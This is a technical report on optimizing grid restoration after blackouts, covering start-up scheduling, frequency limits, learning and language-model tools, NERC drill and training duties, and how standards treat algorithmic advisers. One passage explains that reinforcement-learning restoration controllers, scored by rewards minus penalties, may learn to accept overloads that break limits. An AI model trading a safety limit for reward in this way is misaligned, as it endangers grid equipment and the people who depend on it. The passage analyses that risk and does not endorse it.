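When equipment failed during the 2003 blackout, operators in Ontario had to find new restoration routes while much of the province was still dark. Software could recalculate the sequence. It would have to choose a start time for every generating unit, line and block of load so that customers receive as much energy as possible before a deadline. The schedule must stay within the available cranking power, the hours in which each unit can start, the rate at which it can raise its output, and the limits on voltage and load block size.

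Sun, Liu and Zhang (2011), in *Optimal Generator Start-Up Strategy for Bulk Power System Restoration*, simplified the problem by setting load aside and maximizing generating capability, which they define as the output the units could produce over the whole restoration period minus the power they need for starting. Operators can reconnect load only as fast as generation allows, so finding a good start-up order for the units is a sensible first step.

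### The start-up problem as a mathematical program

The result is a mixed-integer linear program, in which some variables can only be 0 or 1 and every rule is a weighted sum. Let u(i,t) be 1 if unit i has started by step t and 0 if it has not. P(i) is the unit's full output, C(i) its start-up power and s(i) its start time. Sun and colleagues reach a linear form in four stages that add further 0-or-1 variables. A more compact way to write the same idea is:

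minimize Σ [P(i) − C(i)] × s(i), summed over all units

subject to these rules:

- A started unit stays started: u(i,t) ≥ u(i,t−1).
- The start time is the number of steps before the start: s(i) = Σ [1 − u(i,t)], summed over all steps.
- Each unit starts within its window: earliest(i) ≤ s(i) ≤ latest(i).
- Start-up power never exceeds supply: Σ C(i) × u(i,t) ≤ B + Σ G(i,t) in every step, where B is the blackstart unit's output and G(i,t) is what unit i can produce.
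- Output starts after k(i) steps of cranking and rises by at most r(i) per step: G(i,t) ≤ G(i,t−1) + r(i) × u(i,t−1−k(i)), and G(i,t) ≤ P(i).

Minimizing delay is the same as maximizing capability if every unit reaches full output before the period ends. In that case, a 300 MW unit that needs 16 MW to start loses 284 MWh of capability for each hour it waits, no matter when the wait occurs.

There is a deadline for supplying cranking power to a steam unit because one that stays without power too long becomes unavailable for many hours. Other units have an earliest start time, since they cannot accept cranking power until some time after the blackout.

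### One blackstart unit and three others

Suppose a blackstart unit can supply 20 MW, and an operator uses all of it to start three other units, working in half-hour steps over a ten-hour restoration period.

| Unit | Full output | Start-up power | Cranking time | Time from first to full output | Capability lost per hour of delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, gas-fired | 100 MW | 6 MW | 1 hour | 1 hour | 94 MWh |
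| B, hot steam | 300 MW | 16 MW | 2 hours | 2 hours | 284 MWh |
| C, steam | 500 MW | 18 MW | 3 hours | 2 hours | 482 MWh |

The blackstart unit can start any one of these immediately but no two at once, since even A and B together need 22 MW. The other two have to wait until the chosen unit produces power.

| Unit started first | Start of the other two | Capability lost to delay | Capability lost if B must start within an hour |
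|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.5 hours | 1,149 MWh | 2,663 MWh |
| B | 2.5 hours | 1,440 MWh | 1,440 MWh |
| C | 3.5 hours | 1,323 MWh | 2,269 MWh |

If B can wait, it is best to start A, the smallest unit, first. A contributes little itself, but it produces power soonest and so lets the two large units start earliest. Starting the largest unit first, as an operator might do by instinct, loses 174 MWh more. If B cools too far to restart after an hour, it is best to start B first, because the other two orders lose it for the whole period.

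The solver treats the window as a known number, but in practice someone at the plant estimates it. An operator who starts A first gains 291 MWh if B is still hot enough after an hour and a half, and loses 1,223 MWh if it is not. Starting A first is therefore worthwhile only if the operator is at least 81 per cent sure that B will still be hot enough. The program above cannot account for that risk because it does not include probabilities.

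### Why the full problem is harder

Nine generating units with 20 possible start times each can be scheduled in 512 billion ways. Solvers avoid checking them all by discarding whole branches, as they do for rotating outages. Sun and colleagues solved the start-up problem for a hypothetical total blackout of American Electric Power's system in 37.2 seconds, and for a case based on four units that had tripped in Entergy's western region in 1.32 seconds, both fast enough for a control room.

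Adding the grid makes the optimization harder because operators can energize a line only from an end that is already live, so each choice changes which lines they can energize next. Alternating-current power flow also depends on products of voltages and on the sines of angles, which do not fit into a linear program. Most formulations therefore use the direct-current approximation, a linear model that assumes normal voltage everywhere and ignores reactive power, so it omits the voltage limits that often rule out a cranking path during restoration.

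Sun and colleagues decomposed the problem, solving its parts separately and passing corrections between them. One module chose the unit order, another searched for paths, and a third checked voltage and load. On a standard test grid of 39 buses and ten generators, the first timetable, which was optimal if distances were ignored, started units G3 and G6 before the others. The path search then found that no unit could receive power that soon, and that the closest one, G8, was 15 minutes further away. After three revisions, G8 went first, followed by G1 and G9, with G3 and G6 in the next group. They caution that adding constraints from the other modules compromises the guarantee of an optimal answer.

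Other researchers simplify the problem differently:

- Hou, Liu and colleagues (2011), in *Computation of Milestones for Decision Support During System Restoration*, considered a single optimization impractical and divided the work into milestones, which also makes the method easier to move from one grid to another.
- Chopra, Qiu and Shim (2022), in *Parallel Power System Restoration*, split the grid into islands, each with its own blackstart unit, and chose the islands and start-up order together. For very large grids they used a randomized method, which found good solutions on up to 2,000 buses, though such a method does not prove that a better one is impossible.
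- Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Advanced techniques of power system restoration and practical applications in transmission grids*, used approximate dynamic programming, which estimates the value of a partly restored grid instead of calculating it for every possible one.

Expert systems are older than all of these. From the late 1980s, researchers wrote dispatchers' knowledge as rules that a program could apply. The rules could cover matters that equations handle badly, but Sun and colleagues note that a large rule base needs special software and is hard to maintain. Retiring a power plant or adding a line can make dozens of rules wrong.

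### EPRI's planning tools

The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research body that works with utilities, developed the restoration software most visible in North America. Its System Restoration Navigator finds cranking paths, and its Optimal Blackstart Capability tool helps planners decide where to place blackstart units.

Gonzalez, Thomas and colleagues (2018) explain how the Navigator works in *Blackstart Studies for Future Scenarios*. It lists the generators and critical loads near the energized part of the grid and uses a decision tree to choose the next one. It then searches for the shortest path, measuring each line by its charging current instead of its length, so a long overhead route can count as shorter than a few miles of underground cable. An optimal power flow calculation checks voltage and generator limits while changing generator output as little as possible. If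 the check fails, the program tries another path, and if no path works, it picks another target.

The Navigator calculates steady conditions, so it does not capture what happens in the seconds after a breaker closes. In *Online Decision Support Framework for Power System Restoration*, Cordova, Hooshyar and colleagues (2021) ran one of the Navigator's plans through a detailed real-time simulator of the 39-bus grid. The plan had 12 steps, from starting the blackstart unit to energizing another generator. Energizing one 345-kilovolt line raised the voltage at its open end above 400 kilovolts. Starting the second plant's pump motors moved the blackstart unit's voltage well away from normal for about seven seconds. Either event could trip a protective relay and undo the restoration work.

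The combined system is still a concept. Its operator has to enter the simulated outages by hand, and Cordova and colleagues list an automatic link as future work. They also describe the Navigator as primarily a tool for planners. EPRI's 2021 project notice, *Utility-Specific Blackstart and Restoration Strategies and Evaluation*, offered grid operators and utilities an eight- to 12-month study of two islands or zones for $125,000.

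Leaving out transients matters less in planning, because engineers can test each path in a separate simulation. The Navigator can quickly produce alternatives for a missing unit or a damaged line. A plan under EOP-005-3 needs these fallbacks but often has to describe them in general terms.

### How far frequency dips when load returns

The dip after a load block is one transient that recent programs do include. The 0.15 hertz drop calculated earlier for a 5 per cent block is where frequency settles. Before that it falls further, because turbines need several seconds to respond. If the generators together raise their output at a steady rate of R megawatts a second, the greatest fall is

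f₀ × ΔP² ÷ (4 × H × S × R)

On the 100 MW island with an inertia constant of 4 seconds, picking up a 5 MW block with a generation response of 1 MW per second lowers the frequency by 0.94 Hz five seconds after the breaker closes. The dip is proportional to the square of the block size, so halving the block cuts the dip to a quarter. A rule based only on a percentage of capacity does not account for inertia or response speed.

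In *Frequency Nadir-Constrained Power System Restoration Planning with Energy Storage*, Zou, Nikzad and colleagues (2026) add a fuller version of this calculation to a restoration program that schedules lines, units, load blocks and a battery. The permitted load block depends on which units are running, and the program also schedules those units, so the exact problem is nonlinear. They therefore predict the limits for the next few steps, solve a linear program with those limits fixed, keep only the first step, and repeat.

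The test used a modified nine-bus grid with three generators and load blocks of 3 to 16 MW, with one round of actions every two minutes.

| Plan | Largest frequency dip | Time to restore everything |
|---|---|---|
| No frequency limit | More than 3 hertz | Fastest, but unusable |
| 5 per cent rule | About 2 hertz | Slower than with no limit |
| Predicted dip limited to 1 hertz | Within 1 hertz | 94 minutes |
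| The same limit, with a 10 MW battery | Slightly over 1 hertz at times | 50 minutes |

The result for the 5 per cent rule is a useful warning to planners, but it comes from one small grid. It may partly reflect cranking loads and slow steam turbines when few machines are running. Zou and colleagues say the rule could be too cautious elsewhere.

The 1 hertz limit is also loose. It lets frequency on a 60 hertz grid fall to 59.0 hertz, low enough to trip the first automatic load-shedding relays. A North American operator would need a tighter limit, and the plan would then probably take longer than 94 minutes. The paper gives no solution times and leaves voltage limits and multiple islands to future work. It starts from a complete blackout of an undamaged grid, so it gives no evidence of how the method handles unseen damage.

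The battery discharges as a load block connects, which leaves a smaller step for the generators to cover. Field trials in Great Britain showed that batteries could pick up load blocks more than five times as large as synchronous generators of the same capacity could, according to ISON's *System Restoration and Black Start* (2025), a brief from a network of grid operators. The brief adds that generators are still better anchors for large islands, because batteries run out.

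*OPF-Based Optimal Power System Network Restoration Considering Frequency Dynamics* (2025) describes a related program that also uses a nine-bus model. It switches one component per step and starts from a complete blackout unless the user specifies a partial one. That option matters because operators in 2003 and 2011 nearly always had some live grid to build from.

### Restoring a feeder after a fault

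Utilities already use automated restoration routinely on distribution grids, where the task is much easier. They call it FLISR, for fault location, isolation and service restoration. When a tree hits a 5 MW feeder, sensors locate the fault, switches open on either side of it, and another switch connects the customers beyond the fault to a neighbouring feeder. If those customers draw 3 MW, the software mainly has to check that the neighbouring feeder has 3 MW of spare capacity. The rest of the grid holds frequency, and the utility has many such faults a year to learn from. In 2011, Sun and colleagues contrasted the restoration tools that utilities already used in distribution with the near absence of such tools from transmission control rooms.

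Research on distribution restoration now addresses more severe damage, such as when a storm cuts off the main supply and local generators must serve what load they can. This is closer to blackstart, but on a much smaller scale. *Power Distribution System Blackstart Restoration Using Renewable Energy* (2025), a review, divides the methods for this task into analytical, data-driven and machine-learning approaches, and describes mixed-integer programming, an analytical method, as widely used. Learning methods are attractive because a trained network can produce a solution immediately, whereas a solver may take too long when many switches are involved.

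*Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Proximal Policy Optimization for Power Distribution System Restoration* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to train several cooperating controllers to restore load with 2,400 kW of generation, about half the load of one 5 MW feeder. The controllers earn points for each kilowatt restored, weighted by priority, and lose points for line losses and for exceeding a limit. If restoring 100 kW earned them 100 points and the resulting overload lost them 50, they would learn to accept the overload. Raising the penalty makes this less likely, but a solver that treats the limit as a hard rule cannot accept the overload.

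Learned controllers are also weak at handling damage that their training did not include. Graph neural networks are one response. They represent the grid as points joined by lines and apply the same learned calculation at every point, so they can still run when a storm has removed a power line. The quality of their answers then depends on how similar the damage is to the training cases.

### Language models as assistants

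Several papers from autumn 2026 use large language models for part of the work. *An Explainable Agentic AI Framework for Distribution System Load Restoration* (2026) has a model reason about restoration plans using only actions that a separate program has listed as feasible. A power-flow calculation checks each plan before anyone carries it out, and a fallback takes over if the check fails. The model also explains why it chose one plan over others, using the figures from that check.

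*FLARE* (2026) is a harder test because it gives language models degraded observations of a feeder. The models made effective decisions in many conditions but were less reliable in difficult cases. The test covers only restoration after the fault has been isolated, and its grid model omits unbalanced phases and protective relays. The test has not yet been tried with utility data or human operators. Operators would most want help in difficult cases, so an average success rate is a poor measure of the tool's value during a blackout.

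Language models look more convincing in a narrower role. In *Explainable Post-Disaster Grid Observability Recovery Using Human-Oversight Agentic LLMs* (2026), a mixed-integer program calculates the order for restoring damaged grid sensors, and a small language model generates explanations of the result and answers to questions such as which zone still needs work. An error in the language model's output could mislead an operator but could not change the calculated order.

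The methods differ most in how they treat a limit such as a maximum voltage:

| Method | Grid | How it enforces limits | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | Transmission | Hard rules for cranking power; a separate check for voltage | Switching transients |
| System Restoration Navigator | Transmission | Optimal power flow for each target | Events lasting seconds |
| Zou and colleagues | Transmission | Hard limit on the predicted frequency dip | Voltage; errors in the prediction |
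| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | Distribution | Penalty in the score | The controllers may accept a violation |
| Language model with feasibility check | Distribution | Power-flow check before action | Errors in the grid model |

### Which control rooms use such software

Sun and colleagues wrote in 2011 that almost no decision-support tool for restoration had been widely adopted for live use on transmission grids. That may still be true in North America. In 2018, Dominion Energy, a Virginia utility, was evaluating EPRI's tools. Gonzalez and colleagues, three of whom worked at Dominion, wrote that its operators had previously relied on experience to choose the next step and that the Navigator could add guidance during a restoration. EPRI reports that it worked with members to apply its Optimal Blackstart Capability tool in restoration planning. One of the researchers who developed the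 approximate dynamic programming method worked at ISO New England, an RC, but this doesn't show that any control room uses the method.

There appears to be no published case of a North American RC or TOP using an optimizer to direct a live restoration. ISON's brief is based on a November 2024 operators' meeting that CAISO and ERCOT attended, and the only restoration software it describes is British.

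That software is the Restoration Decision Support Tool of the National Energy System Operator (NESO), which runs Great Britain's grid. According to the consultation draft of NESO's *Electricity System Restoration Assurance Framework 2026/27*, the tool will combine live grid data, forecasts and pre-agreed restoration plans to recommend routes to control engineers and show the condition of each zone. According to ISON, it will also estimate restoration times for each region and suggest how to expand and join islands. NESO planned to test the first phase in the first half of 2026, have it in the control room by the end of that year, and deliver the full functions over two more years. It expects the tool to reduce the mental load on engineers. Ding (2025) reports in *DELIVER* that National Grid, which owns transmission lines in England and Wales, is also studying whether a digital twin (a continuously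 updated simulation) could support restoration decisions.

Great Britain has a reason to adopt optimization and machine learning for restoration sequencing before North America does, because by 31 December 2026 its grid must be capable of restoring 60 per cent of demand in every region within 24 hours, and all demand within five days. EOP-005 and EOP-006 set no such time limits, so a faster sequence does not help a North American transmission operator comply.

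### Unknown breakers, phone calls and missing experience

An optimizer needs data on which breakers are open, which lines are damaged and which units can start, and operators often do not have this information in the first hours of a blackout. If each step of the 12-step plan in EPRI's test had a 2 per cent chance of meeting equipment that was not in its expected state, the whole plan would work as written only 78 per cent of the time. A program that recalculates in 37 seconds is useful when the plan fails, provided somebody can enter what has changed.

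That information may arrive late or not at all. In its draft, NESO assumes that the condition of transmission equipment will be uncertain at the start, and warns that mobile and landline phones may work only briefly. NESO's tool will also draw on the control room's monitoring software, whose estimates of grid conditions can fail in a blackout. EPRI's programme page *Emergency Operations and Blackstart* lists work on an estimator designed to keep functioning in such conditions.

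Zou and colleagues report that some programs schedule repair crews together with switching, but most of the models described above assume that instructions take effect on time. Their plan has 47 two-minute rounds without the battery and 25 with it. NESO is asking distribution companies to connect one block of demand every ten minutes. At that pace, the two plans would take nearly eight hours and a little over four. The battery would still nearly halve the time, but the pace of the people and switches matters more than the choice of plan. In Ontario in 2003, each stage also needed a conference call among several companies.

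NESO estimates that connecting demand blocks ten minutes apart would cut the time to restore 60 per cent of demand by about a third compared with existing capability. Its model assumes that one block in 20 fails to connect, and reducing that to one in 100 would cut the time by 24 per cent. The chance of connecting 20 blocks in a row without a failure would rise from 36 to 82 per cent. Operators can achieve these gains through remote switches, better data and agreed procedures, without an optimizer.

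A block may fail because it is larger or smaller than expected, and its size is hard to predict when homes have solar panels and batteries. Generators can also behave unexpectedly. Gonzalez and colleagues simulated a weak grid with a solar plant running and found that connecting 10 MW of load lowered frequency enough to trip the plant. Dominion therefore keeps solar generation disconnected during restoration.

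Engineers have very few real blackouts from which to correct such assumptions. Cold load pickup, industrial recovery and customers' behaviour after a national outage are all poorly understood. NESO calls the subject under-researched and expects that much of the forecast demand may never appear. Errors in these assumptions affect a learned controller through its simulator and an optimizer through its inputs. With an optimizer, an engineer can at least change the assumed load and run it again to see whether the recommended sequence changes.

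## Training, drills and proof that a restoration plan works

Large blackouts are so rare that most operators will never restore a grid outside training. NERC's two restoration standards therefore require training, drills, equipment tests and a periodic check of the restoration plan.

| Duty | Who must do it | How often | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train System Operators in restoration | RC | Every year | EOP-006-3, R7 |
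| Hold a restoration drill, exercise or simulation | RC | Twice per calendar year | EOP-006-3, R8 |
| Invite each TOP and Generator Operator in the plans | RC | At least once every two calendar years | EOP-006-3, R8 |
| Take part when invited | TOP, Generator Operator | Every time | EOP-005-3, R10 and R16 |
| Train System Operators in restoration | TOP | Every year | EOP-005-3, R8 |
| Train field switching staff who have special restoration tasks | TOP, and the Transmission Owners and Distribution Providers in its plan | Two hours every two calendar years | EOP-005-3, R9 |
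| Train staff who start blackstart units | Generator Operator | Two hours every two calendar years | EOP-005-3, R15 |
| Test each Blackstart Resource | Generator Operator, to the TOP's requirements | At least every three calendar years | EOP-005-3, R7 and R14 |
| Verify that the plan works | TOP | At least every five years | EOP-005-3, R6 |

If a TOP with five shifts is invited to a drill every two years and sends a different shift each time, it will take ten years for every shift to attend. Shifts therefore have to rely on annual training between drills. R8 of EOP-005-3 lists the subjects of that training, including priorities, cranking paths and synchronizing, but sets no minimum hours and does not require simulation.

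### What the five-year check covers

Under R6, a TOP must verify that its plan "accomplishes its intended function" by analysing actual events, by simulation or by testing. It must show that its Blackstart Resources can supply the cranking paths and the first loads, and that its generators can control voltage and frequency. It must also establish the size and location of the loads needed to control voltage and frequency.

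Steady-state simulation calculates voltages and power flows after the grid settles from a switching step. Dynamic simulation covers the seconds before the grid settles, when motors start and frequency dips. The previous version of R6 called for "steady state and dynamic simulations", and companies feared auditors would expect both for every step. NERC added "a combination of" to clarify that the two together should cover the overall process.

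The change saves a lot of unnecessary work, because dynamic simulation reveals little about connecting a 5 MW feeder to a 1,500 MW island. It reveals much more when the island is only 100 MW, as in the earlier example. But R6 leaves engineers to decide which steps need dynamic simulation, and if they choose wrongly, they can miss a problem such as the overvoltage in EPRI's test.

FERC (2016), in a review conducted with NERC and its regional bodies, examined the restoration plans of nine companies with major grid responsibilities, all of which used computer simulation. They typically studied the main and backup cranking paths, the loss of one blackstart unit, and the surge when a power plant's motors start. Some also simulated a short circuit, but generally only in the later stages of restoration, because an early one would most likely trip the generator. The studies therefore give little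 evidence of how well a first island would survive a short circuit.

R6 requires a TOP to verify only the electrical aspects of its plan, so a plan can pass even if crews would arrive after the substation batteries had run out, or if the telephones would fail. The companies that set a target time for restoring their systems chose seven to 16 hours, assuming few problems, but most of the nine had needed longer in simulations. New York took about 30 hours in 2003, though it had a whole state to restore.

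FERC's reviewers found that a TOP could change a blackstart unit or cranking path and wait up to five years to verify the new plan. The nine companies already rechecked their plans after significant changes, but the reviewers still recommended measures to address the gap, possibly including a change to the standard. EOP-005-3, which NERC's Board adopted a year later, kept the five-year interval and did not require earlier verification after a change.

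NERC also declined to require revised plans for temporary changes, although the reviewers had wanted to include any that lasted an extended period. It did not want TOPs to have to update their plans every time maintenance or construction altered the grid. As a result, a TOP would not have to revise or recheck its plan if a failed transformer blocked a cranking path for eight months.

### Testing the blackstart units

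In the test held every three years, a blackstart unit must start without power from the grid and energize a bus. If it cannot energize a bus during the test, the tester may instead affirm that it could, for example after checking the relay that closes the breaker. The test does not require the unit to start another power plant, which is its main job in a blackout.

Some of the companies FERC reviewed went further than the required test. They isolated a cranking path, energized it from the blackstart unit, started the next plant's motors and connected that plant's generator to load. This is a much harder test, since some of those motors are rated at 10,000 horsepower, or about 7.5 MW. It also lets engineers compare their simulations with measurements. But it is possible only where a company can isolate the path without cutting off customers. FERC's reviewers therefore recommended further study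 instead of a stricter rule, and EOP-005-3 kept the simpler test.

In a follow-up review in 2018, nine volunteer utilities verified that they had enough blackstart resources (Troutman Energy Report, 2018). During Winter Storm Elliott in December 2022, however, more than 150 units designated for blackstart, totalling about 19,000 MW, had outages, according to NERC's *Blackstart Resource Availability and Readiness in the Eastern and Western Interconnections* (2025). Both findings can be true, because a utility can have enough designated units and still lose many of them in the same cold spell. In Texas in February 2011, ten units with 687 of the region's 1,150 MW of blackstart capacity were unavailable.

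A successful blackstart test in April is weak evidence that the unit will start in January. FERC's reviewers found that companies did not typically test blackstart units in extreme temperatures, because they needed many of the same units to meet peak demand. NERC now recommends considering regular start-up tests on backup fuel, in extreme cold where possible, and accepts tabletop exercises where winter tests are impractical. Tabletop exercises can reveal missing steps in a procedure, but not equipment that will fail in the cold, such as a valve that freezes.

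### A drill from scenario to lessons learned

FERC's reviewers watched several restoration drills led by unnamed RCs. An RC normally plans a drill several months ahead and trains operators on particular topics beforehand. Its staff and the other companies' coordinators agree on a starting condition, such as a total blackout, a partial one that leaves islands, or a blackout in which a cyberattack has disabled some control systems. They also prepare "injects", unexpected problems to introduce during the drill, such as a lost transmission line or a dead substation battery.

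In the drills the reviewers watched, the first task was to get off-site power to nuclear plants. TOPs identified their blackstart units and agreed with the RC on routes, some of which crossed other companies' areas. In one drill they reported their progress on tracking forms, which the RC used to update its model of the grid. Later they joined islands, with the RC's approval where the islands belonged to different TOPs in its area. The RC usually recommended which ties to close first.

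After the drills, the organizers collected feedback. In one drill, TOPs reported problems with their blackstart plans, the simulator and coordination between companies. TOPs typically told the RC about weaknesses in their plans and then tried to correct them.

The reviewers found that drills tended to neglect the return of control of generation to the Balancing Authority. This step comes near the end of a restoration, so organizers usually scheduled it for the end of the session, where it could get too little attention. NERC responded by adding it to the annual training required by EOP-005-3. An RC could also start some drills from a half-restored grid, so that the handover came earlier in the session. EOP-006-3 lets the RC choose the scenario, so an RC could comply by rehearsing the same total blackout twice a year, every year.

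### Tabletop exercises and simulators

A drill under EOP-006-3 can be a discussion around a table or a full simulation.

| | Tabletop exercise | Operator training simulator |
|---|---|---|
| What staff do | Talk through the steps they would take | Operate a copy of their control-room tools on a simulated grid |
| How a mistake comes to light | Somebody has to notice it | Simulated frequency or voltage goes out of limits |
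| Best use | Roles, telephone calls and gaps in the written plan | Load blocks, voltage control and the order of switching |
| Main weakness | Nobody learns whether a step would work electrically | It leaves out whatever its model leaves out |

Most of the nine companies used simulators, which FERC's reviewers considered more realistic than tabletop exercises. But tabletop exercises are better for finding problems such as two companies each expecting the other to open a breaker.

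### Restoring the grid without control-room data

The 2016 review left open how operators would restore a grid if they lost SCADA, the system that collects readings from substations and lets operators control equipment remotely. FERC (2017) studied this with eight companies, partly because of the December 2015 cyberattack on Ukraine's grid. All eight said they could still carry out their restoration plans, but more slowly and with more people in the field.

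The companies' confidence is plausible for the early stages. Blackstart units do not need SCADA to start, and plant operators can report frequency by telephone. The companies would track progress on marked-up paper diagrams and calculate each island's reserves in spreadsheets. Later, as islands join, they would lack the software that estimates conditions across the grid, and some might keep islands separate for longer to limit the risk. Ontario's operators had to work in much the same way during part of the 2003 restoration.

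FERC's reviewers recommended that companies practise this situation, including with the support staff who would collect readings and run studies. One company had already done so and decided to give refresher training to staff who do not normally monitor substations. EOP-005-3 doesn't clearly cover these staff. Its requirement R8 applies to System Operators, and R9 applies to field switching staff with "unique tasks", a phrase that NERC left each company to define. An engineer running power-flow studies or a line worker reading a substation meter could fall outside both.

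### What a passed drill proves about judgment

Neither restoration standard defines what counts as passing a drill. Auditors check that a reliability coordinator held its drills and invited the right companies, and that the transmission operators took part, but they don't check whether anyone made good decisions.

A successful drill is good evidence that people know the plan, can reach one another and understand their roles. It is weaker evidence of judgment, because participants have usually just been trained on the subject and know that something will go wrong. The problems they face are also ones that the organizers thought of.

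A short simulator session that repeats one kind of decision under different conditions tests judgment better than a day-long restoration drill that includes it once. Suppose an operator makes the wrong choice one time in ten when deciding whether an island is steady enough to join another. If each drill contains one such decision, the trainer needs 29 drills for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one mistake. With ten such decisions in each drill, the trainer needs only three.

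Giving the same scenario to several shifts can also show where the plan is unclear. The two operators described earlier, who disagreed about when to start the steam plant, could both defend their choices. If the shifts split evenly between those choices, the plan probably leaves open a question that its writers could settle in advance. Trainers should write down the acceptable answers before the session, because afterwards almost any choice that kept the island running will look reasonable.

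### Load-shed drills without a federal requirement

EOP-011-4 does not require drills, although operators are far more likely to have to cut load than to restart a dead grid. Many operators practise anyway. *Managing Periods of Bulk Power System Instability (Part 2)*, an article from MRO, the regional reliability body for the middle of the continent, describes periodic drills, simulator sessions and training at MRO's member companies. Many of these companies use software that shows the load on each circuit, prompts the operator to confirm each action and rotates the outages.

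The three managers at SPP and two utilities who wrote the article credit this practice with the quick load cuts of February 2021. They had no companies that had not drilled to compare with, and they acknowledge that the long warning before the storm also helped. Their claim is still believable, because speed in a routine task usually improves with practice.

Load shedding is also easier to score than restoration. A trainer can record how many minutes the cut took, how close it came to the megawatts ordered, and whether it included any critical feeders. Requiring one drill a year would add little burden, since Texas law already provides for two. The drills should include both orders to prepare a cut and orders to make one, since confusion between the two caused outages in California in 2022.

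### Drills for staff who use an advisory tool

Software that recommends the next step in a restoration changes what a drill has to test. The operator still needs to know the plan, but also has to recognize bad advice without wasting time on good advice. A trainer would need at least these situations:

| Situation | What the trainer arranges | What a good response looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Sound advice | Nothing unusual | The operator checks it briefly and acts |
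| Stale data | A breaker is open in the simulator but closed in the tool's data | The operator asks the field crew before energizing the line |
| Wrong assumption | Returning feeders draw three times their usual load, while the tool assumes twice | The operator notices the deeper frequency dips and connects smaller blocks |
| Wrong priority | The tool delays a nuclear plant's off-site power in order to restore more homes | The operator rejects the advice and logs the reason |
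| No advice | The tool stops halfway through the restoration | The operator continues from the plan and paper diagrams |

The trainer has to plant the tool's errors, because if a tool is wrong once in 20 recommendations, a drill with ten recommendations has a 60 per cent chance of containing no error. The simulator must also differ from the tool's model of the grid. If both use the same model, the tool's predictions will come true in every drill, and operators will learn to trust it more than they should.

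Trainers should report wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected recommendations separately, because operators who make different kinds of error can get the same overall score. Suppose a drill contains 20 recommendations, four of them wrong. An operator who accepts all 20 makes 16 correct decisions but carries out every dangerous step. An operator who rejects the four wrong recommendations and four good ones also makes 16 correct decisions, but loses time on safe steps. For some decisions, trainers could also ask operators to write down their own choice before seeing the tool's, which would show how often the advice changed their minds and whether it did so for the better.

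A separate drill should take the tool away in the middle of a restoration. An operator who has followed its recommendations for three hours may not know which unit is closest to its limit or why the last feeder was chosen. The tool would also probably fail at the worst time, because it depends on live SCADA readings and becomes unreliable when they do. Some shifts should therefore run the whole scenario without the tool, which would also give the company a baseline for judging whether it improves their decisions.

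## Putting an algorithmic tool inside an emergency or restoration plan

NERC's emergency and restoration standards regulate written plans and the people who carry them out. None of the three standards mentions optimizers or learned models, so a company's duties depend on whether it uses one to draft the plan, advise the System Operator during an emergency, or switch equipment without waiting for a person.

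### Drafting, advising and acting

| Use | Example | Clauses that matter most | What the RC sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting offline | A solver proposes feeders to rotate or cranking paths to list | EOP-011-4 R1, R2 and R8; EOP-005-3 R1 and R6 | The finished plan, but not a distribution company's R8 plan, which goes to the TOP |
| Advising in the control room | Software recommends the next feeder, unit or path | EOP-011-4 R1 to R4; EOP-005-3 R1, R2 and R5 | Whatever the plan states about the tool |
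| Acting by itself | Software opens or closes breakers | EOP-011-4 R1; EOP-005-3 R1 | Probably a separate submission under another standard |

An algorithmic tool causes the least trouble when it only drafts the plan. If a solver chooses the feeders for rotating outages, EOP-011-4 applies to its list as it would to one an engineer made by hand. The RC reviews the plans of TOPs and BAs under R3 and can require corrections under R4, but nobody has to tell it that software wrote them. A restoration plan must also pass the five-year check under R6 of EOP-005-3. If engineers simulate the plan on the same grid model that the optimizer used, this check can miss errors in the model. For example, a cable wrongly recorded as an overhead line would be misrepresented in both the optimization and the simulation.

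An advisory tool influences the choices that a plan leaves to the operator on shift, and it can create conflicts that are not visible in the plans. For example, two BAs might each use software that relies on the same 500 MW of imports from a neighbour. Each plan would look sound on its own, and the RC's review under R3 could catch the conflict only if the plans stated the software's assumptions.

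For restoration, R2 of EOP-005-3 requires the TOP to describe changed roles and tasks to the companies named in its plan before the plan takes effect. If a distribution company's crews must now confirm breaker positions for the tool, the TOP should therefore tell the company in advance. R5 requires the approved plan to be in both the primary and backup control rooms, and a plan whose steps depend on the tool is of little use in the backup room unless the tool is installed there too.

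Software that cuts load by itself is not the "operator-controlled manual Load shedding" that the first edition of EOP-011 required. A central controller that acts on low voltage, like the one tested in HADREC, would probably count as a remedial action scheme, because NERC's definition of a UVLS programme excludes central control. Under PRC-012-2, the standard for such schemes, the RC must review a new or functionally modified scheme before it enters service. Retraining the controller would almost certainly need a review, because a change to a scheme's logic counts as a functional modification unless it only corrects an error. The RC has up to four months to complete the review.

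It is harder to see how software could act alone in a restoration. Part 1.3 of EOP-005-3 puts reconnection with other TOPs under the RC's direction. An Operating Instruction is defined as a command from operating personnel, so a neighbouring company would have no duty to obey a switching message sent directly by software.

### Whether a retrained model needs the RC's approval

R4 of EOP-005-3 requires a Transmission Operator (TOP) to submit a revised plan when the revision would change its ability to carry out the plan. It sets separate deadlines for unplanned and planned permanent changes to the Bulk Electric System (BES). A company that installs or retrains a model has to decide whether it has made such a change.

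The wording suggests it has not. Both deadlines depend on a modification to the BES, which NERC's glossary defines mainly as transmission equipment operated at 100 kilovolts or more and the generators connected to it. A trained model is not transmission equipment or a generator. The drafters' rationale, printed with NERC's *Reliability Standard EOP-005-3*, also lists changes that need no submission if they don't matter to carrying out the plan, including new element numbers and "device changes". If a company can replace a device without resubmitting its plan, it can presumably replace software without resubmitting it too.

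The argument for showing the RC anyway rests on the purpose of R4. In its 2017 petition, NERC said it meant "BES modifications" to "capture changes that affect the implementation of a restoration plan". The rationale printed with the standard adds another test, whether a change would "impact the RC's ability to monitor and direct restoration efforts". If an RC expects a TOP to follow one route and finds it energizing another on software's advice, the RC has lost some of that ability.

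The textual argument is the better one, because both passages explain which changes to the grid matter and neither turns software into part of the grid. But R1 does much of the work that R4 leaves undone. It requires the TOP to implement a plan that its RC has approved, so a TOP that rewrites its plan to include a tool needs approval before operators can rely on the new text. Whether a retrained model needs approval then depends on what the plan allows it to do:

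- If the model still only ranks cranking paths that the plan already lists, the RC has approved every answer it can give, and the TOP can install it without a submission.
- If the new version can also propose unlisted paths or larger load blocks, the plan has to change, and the RC must approve it first.
- If the TOP retrained the model because a line or generator had changed permanently, the change to the grid may trigger R4 by itself.

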